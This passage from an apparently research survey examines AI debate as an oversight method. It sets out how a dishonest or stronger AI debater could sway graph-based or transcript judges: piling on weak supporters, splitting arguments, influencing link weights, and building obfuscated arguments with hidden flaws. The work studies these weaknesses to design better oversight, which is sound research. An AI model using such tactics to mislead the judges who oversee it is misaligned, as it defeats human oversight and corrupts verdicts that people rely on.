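Most of the agreement seems to come from adding up the attacks. GRASP ranked arguments in almost the reverse order of their total incoming attack, with a correlation of about −0.96. One variant scaled the attack scores down before applying the rule, and its rankings matched that reversed order almost exactly. Agreement between judges was still 0.60 and 0.61 with this variant, so the defences contributed little to the gain. Adding up dozens of scores per argument also cancels some of the random error in each score, whereas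 a direct ranking is a single answer. Averaging many direct rankings from each judge might narrow the gap.

On average, the attack scores do distinguish a point's matching counterpoint from other arguments. Misra and colleagues tested the scores, with nearly the same set of judges, on 152 pairs of points and counterpoints that people had written for a debating website. Counterpoints averaged 0.76 for their attacks on the points they were paired with, while other arguments averaged 0.38 for attacks on the same points. But the matching counterpoint received the highest attack score only 23% of the time.

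On small artificial graphs, GRASP broke only 0.3% of the ordering conditions. Those conditions and GRASP are both based on the idea that an argument is strong if other arguments counter its attackers. The test therefore shows that GRASP implements this idea, but not that the idea identifies better arguments.

Human votes provide an outside check, at least on persuasiveness. Misra and colleagues added up the GRASP strengths on each side of 5,717 debates and predicted that voters would find the side with the higher total more convincing. The predictions were right 49.3% of the time, and the difference in strength was almost uncorrelated with the vote margin (−0.009). The side against the motion won 59% of the debates in the full collection, so always predicting that side would have done better.

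Misra and colleagues conclude that GRASP measures how well an argument withstands attack rather than how convincing people find it. Its failure to predict the votes is consistent with that, but random scores would also have failed. The attack scores in this test came from RoBERTa, a much older and smaller language model, instead of the six judges, so the failure could be due to poor scores as well as to the rule.

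## Does a graph protect the verdict from a stronger debater?

No experiment has shown that a graph protects the verdict from a stronger debater. No study from 2024 to late 2026 appears to have varied debater strength while a judge decided the same questions from both transcripts and argument graphs. There are reasons to expect a graph to help, but the formulas that compute verdicts from a graph also give a strong debater new ways to win, such as adding many weak arguments.

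### What a test would compare

A test would use a fixed set of questions with known answers. In some debates, the debaters would be equally strong, and in others the stronger one would defend the wrong answer. A judge would decide every debate twice, once from the transcript and once from the graph. Suppose, with invented figures, that the stronger debater lowers the judge's accuracy from 76% to 64% with transcripts, but only from 74% to 70% with graphs. The graph would then have protected the verdict, even though the judge was slightly less accurate with graphs when the debaters were equal.

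The stronger debater would also have to defend the right answer in some debates. A judge that ignored the debate and guessed would be right half the time, however skilled the debaters were. A useful format must limit the harm from skilled arguments for wrong answers and keep the benefit of skilled arguments for right ones.

Existing experiments answer only part of this question. In the transcript experiments where accuracy rose with debater strength, models mostly debated copies of themselves. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as judges of claims about Covid and climate. Their accuracy was more stable with debate than with consultancy, but GPT-4o's still depended on the debaters' strength and on who spoke first. Han and colleagues compared formats on real debates, but did not measure or vary the speakers' strength. GRASP's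 rankings did not predict which side voters found convincing.

### Why a graph might help

Khan and colleagues found that model judges favored longer arguments even when they were worse and less persuasive. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that repetition has a similar effect when several models debate how to grade an answer, because the other models stop questioning a point that comes up early and often. If a debater makes the same point five times, a graph can record it as one argument with one score.

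A graph also shows which objections have no answer, because they have no incoming attack. In a transcript, a debater can respond to an objection by changing the subject, and the judge has to notice that the objection went unanswered. If Bob had replied to the passport objection by praising Bali's beaches, the graph would show the beaches as a second reason for the trip and leave the objection at full strength.

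Finally, a judge can check each link separately. It can decide whether the expedited service answers the passport objection by reading only those two arguments. This might help because, as Elasky and colleagues point out, extra one-sided text can give misleading support to a bad answer or make the judge more inclined to agree. But some arguments make sense only in the context of the whole debate.

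These benefits depend on an accurate graph, and even with one, a formula may not penalize evasion. Without Bob's rebuttal, Bali scored 0.60 under DF-QuAD. If Bob brings up the beaches instead, and they count as a supporting argument with a score of 0.5, Bali's score rises to 0.65. Changing the subject therefore helps Bob, even though everyone can see that he didn't answer the objection.

### How many weak arguments outweigh a strong one

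Suppose the root claim starts with a strength of 0.5 and faces one strong attack, scored at 0.8. The debater defending it has only weak arguments, each scored at 0.3. The table shows the root claim's final strength as the debater adds more of these arguments.

| Supporting arguments | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.355 | 0.481 |
| 3 | 0.429 | 0.505 |
| 4 | 0.480 | 0.569 |
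| 5 | 0.516 | 0.664 |

With a threshold of 0.5, five weak arguments outweigh the strong attack under DF-QuAD, and three are enough under the quadratic energy semantics. In general, if the attack has strength *a* and each of *k* supporters has strength *s*, the root rises above 0.5 when

$$k>\frac{\ln(1-a)}{\ln(1-s)}\ \text{(DF-QuAD)},\qquad k>\frac{a}{s}\ \text{(quadratic energy)}.$$

The two rules differ most when an attack has the maximum strength of 1. Four supporters with a strength of 0.3 each can outweigh that attack under quadratic energy, but no number of weak supporters can do so under DF-QuAD.

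Neither rule penalizes a debater for a bad argument. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) prove in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* that under both rules a link with a weight of zero changes nothing, and that in graphs without cycles, raising the weight of a support link never lowers its target's strength. So if a new supporter of the root has no other links, adding it may raise the root's strength but can't lower it. A human audience, by contrast, might lose confidence in a speaker who offered ten feeble reasons.

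Answering the weak arguments can take a lot of work. A rebuttal with a strength of 0.8 reduces a supporter from 0.3 to 0.06. If the debater makes ten such arguments, the opponent has to rebut seven before the root falls below 0.5 under DF-QuAD. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a similar problem in debates without graphs. Some misleading arguments sound plausible and take a long time to refute, so a dishonest debater can use them to stall until the judge runs out of patience.

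A debater can also split one argument into several. Bob could replace "Bali is warm" with "the days are warm", "the nights are warm" and "you won't need a coat". If the original argument scored 0.6, the three parts would have to score about 0.26 each to have the same combined effect under DF-QuAD. But when a model scores arguments one at a time, nothing makes it lower the scores that much. If each part also scored 0.6, their combined strength would be 0.94.

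Whoever decides where one argument ends and the next begins therefore has some control over the verdict. When a model extracts the arguments, a debater can try to influence where the model separates them by numbering the points or giving each its own paragraph.

*Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (2020) describes a model of strategic argumentation in which players take turns adding arguments to a graph to bring about the outcome they want. Each player draws on the arguments available to them and loses when they can no longer achieve that outcome. A language model can keep writing new arguments, so it is much less constrained by running out.

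The calculations apply only to computed verdicts. A judge that reads the graph could recognize that Bob's three points are one, but it could also be swayed by the longer list. Judges that read transcripts are biased toward length, which is a reason to test whether graph-reading judges are too.

### What filters, limits and weights cost

One defence is to remove repeated arguments. Jin and colleagues compare the text of each new argument with arguments one level up and with others aimed at the same target, and discard it if the similarity is above a threshold. This catches simple repetition, but arguments with similar wording can differ in meaning. "The expedited service takes two weeks" and "the expedited service takes six weeks" differ by one word and support opposite conclusions. A filter strict enough to catch reworded repeats could also delete a rebuttal that uses much of the same wording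 as the claim it answers.

Limiting the number of arguments stops a debater from adding them indefinitely. The graphs that Han and colleagues build have a fixed size. With *N* speakers and *D* levels, each has

$$1+(2D-1)N$$

nodes, including the root. The cost is that a speaker with five good independent reasons gets no more first-level arguments than a speaker with one. The limit also applies to speakers and not sides, so a side with more speakers still gets more arguments.

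Having one model write every speaker's arguments could reduce a more fluent speaker's advantage, but it could also weaken a good debater's most precise point. Han and colleagues did not test either effect.

Link weights are a more flexible defence. They scale down an argument's strength before the formula combines it with the others. If every weak argument in the example had a weight of 0.5, its effective strength would be 0.15. The debater would then need ten of them instead of five under DF-QuAD, or six instead of three under quadratic energy. Weights make this strategy harder but don't prevent it, and the model can also get the weights wrong.

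A formula could also count only the strongest argument on each side. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) describes a max-based rule, for graphs with only attacks, that favours the quality of attackers over their number. If the rule were extended to supporters, the root would stay at 0.25 however many arguments of strength 0.3 the debater added, but five independent witnesses would also count for no more than one.

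### How link weights can change the verdict

Link weights can control the verdict almost completely. Yin and colleagues study how to choose these weights so that a particular argument reaches a desired strength. They want to let people challenge a system's output, for example when a user thinks a film recommender has rated a film too highly.

Their method changes each weight slightly and measures how much the target argument's strength moves. It then adjusts all the weights to bring that strength closer to the goal, and repeats until the strength is within 0.01 of it. They tested the method on random graphs with 10 to 100 arguments, using DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and a third rule. The goal was always halfway between the lowest and highest strengths that any choice of weights could produce. The method reached the goal every time, in less than 1.5 seconds on average.

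Yin and colleagues also show how to find that range. In the example with one attacker at 0.8 and five supporters at 0.3, changing only the weights can give the root any strength from 0.10 to 0.92 under DF-QuAD.

Debaters don't normally set the weights, but they can try to persuade the model that does. With only one supporter, the root passes if the attack's weight falls below 0.375. Convincing the model that a sound objection is mostly irrelevant can therefore change the verdict, just as adding four more supporters can. Yin and colleagues did not test debaters or language models, so their experiments show how weights can affect the verdict but don't measure how easily a debater could influence them.

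### Debaters that plan with argument trees

Argument graphs can help debaters as well as judges. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, built a system called TreeDebater that prepares for a debate by writing possible claims, objections to them and replies to those objections. It then estimates how well each claim would hold up. Let $f_0(x)$ be an argument's initial score, *k* the number of further replies considered, and *γ* a discount for replies that may never be made. The argument's value is

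$$f_k(x)=f_0(x)-\gamma\max_y f_{k-1}(y),$$

where *y* ranges over the possible replies to *x*. The formula assumes that the opponent will choose the most damaging one. With invented scores, a claim at 0.8 that faces an objection at 0.6 is worth 0.32 if *γ* is 0.8. If the debater has an answer to the objection with a score of 0.5, the claim is worth 0.64. TreeDebater can use these values to choose claims it is prepared to defend.

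During the debate, the system keeps a second kind of tree that records which claims the other side has attacked. It uses this tree to decide whether to rebut an attack, reinforce an earlier claim or make a new one.

Human audiences usually found TreeDebater more persuasive than Agent4Debate, an earlier debating system. When both systems ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash in full debates, opinion shifted toward TreeDebater in 46% of cases and toward Agent4Debate in 13%. With DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 40% and 30%, though Agent4Debate's rebuttals and closing speeches received slightly higher ratings.

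The samples were small, with four motions for Gemini and seven for DeepSeek, and three participants for each debate. On four of the seven DeepSeek motions, the same side won whichever system argued for it. TreeDebater also revised its speeches using feedback from a simulated audience and a length-control tool, so the trees may not account for all of its advantage.

A debater that plans this way will tend to choose claims that survive attack, and those claims also score well in a graph. That is useful if the claims survive because they are true. However, Wang and colleagues measured persuasion on motions with no correct answer and did not use a graph judge.

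A debater can also work directly toward a higher score. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, give each model a graph of its own beliefs and have it try to maximize the strength of its main thesis. With *n* claims whose strengths are $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the default formula is

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i\right)\frac{n}{n+1}=\frac{\sum_i s_i}{n+1}.$$

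The system shows the model how much it would gain by strengthening its claims, adding one or withdrawing the weakest. Adding a claim raises the thesis's strength only if the claim is stronger than the thesis already is. For example, three claims at 0.8 give the thesis a strength of 0.60, and adding a fourth at 0.3 lowers it to 0.54, whereas under DF-QuAD adding weak claims can raise the thesis's strength.

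Splitting can still help, because replacing one of the three claims with two scored at 0.8 raises the thesis's score to 0.64. Giovannelli and Kent expect cross-examination to correct inflated scores. They focus on questions without settled answers, so their experiments don't show whether a higher score means a more accurate belief.

### Long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find

A dishonest debater that can make a long argument whose flaw is too hard to find may not need to add weak ones. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*, and they encountered it in debates between people about physics questions. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is wrong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes this as the primary way debate could fail to reach the result that a full examination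 of the argument would give.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known not to be prime but which nobody has factored. The dishonest debater picks a suitable number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of those claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to make progress on factoring the number to know which.

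More realistic arguments hide the flaw among many plausible steps. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and implies the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After repeating this enough times, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated many false claims to use as assumptions.

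If the opponent can't tell which step of an argument is flawed, they can't target it with an attack link, so the graph would show every step as unattacked. Each step looks sound on its own, so it would get a high base score and, with no attacks against it, keep that score. The grounded labelling would also accept every step because none is attacked. Checking links one at a time would probably miss the flaw too. If one of 30 steps is wrong, checking five at random finds it only 17% of the time.

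DF-QuAD makes this worse because it treats supporting arguments as separate reasons, even when the conclusion needs all of them to be true. Suppose a long argument has 30 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. But if the graph lists them as 30 supporters with scores of 0.95, their combined strength is almost 1. If the opponent attacks the root by arguing that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the attack scores 0.8, the root still ends at 0.60.

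Transcripts don't solve the problem either. The debate instructions in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) include the rule "Dropped arguments are considered conceded", and a judge following it would also accept the steps that the opponent could not refute. A graph shows that a step has gone unanswered, but not whether the opponent accepts it or just can't find its flaw.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose letting the opponent express doubt without locating the flaw. The prover breaks its argument into subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then chooses a probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither debater can find an error in the estimates, the estimator wins. In a graph,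 this would be like letting the opponent set the base scores of the steps instead of requiring it to attack one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using little more computation than the prover. In a later version, they corrected an error in the main theorem by changing their definition of a stable argument. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't greatly change the probability of its conclusion.

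However, the protocol rejects correct arguments that aren't stable, unless the prover can find a stable argument for the same conclusion. For example, a correct proof with 30 necessary steps could be rejected. If the estimator gave each step a 95% chance of being right and treated the steps as independent, it would give the conclusion only a 21% chance.
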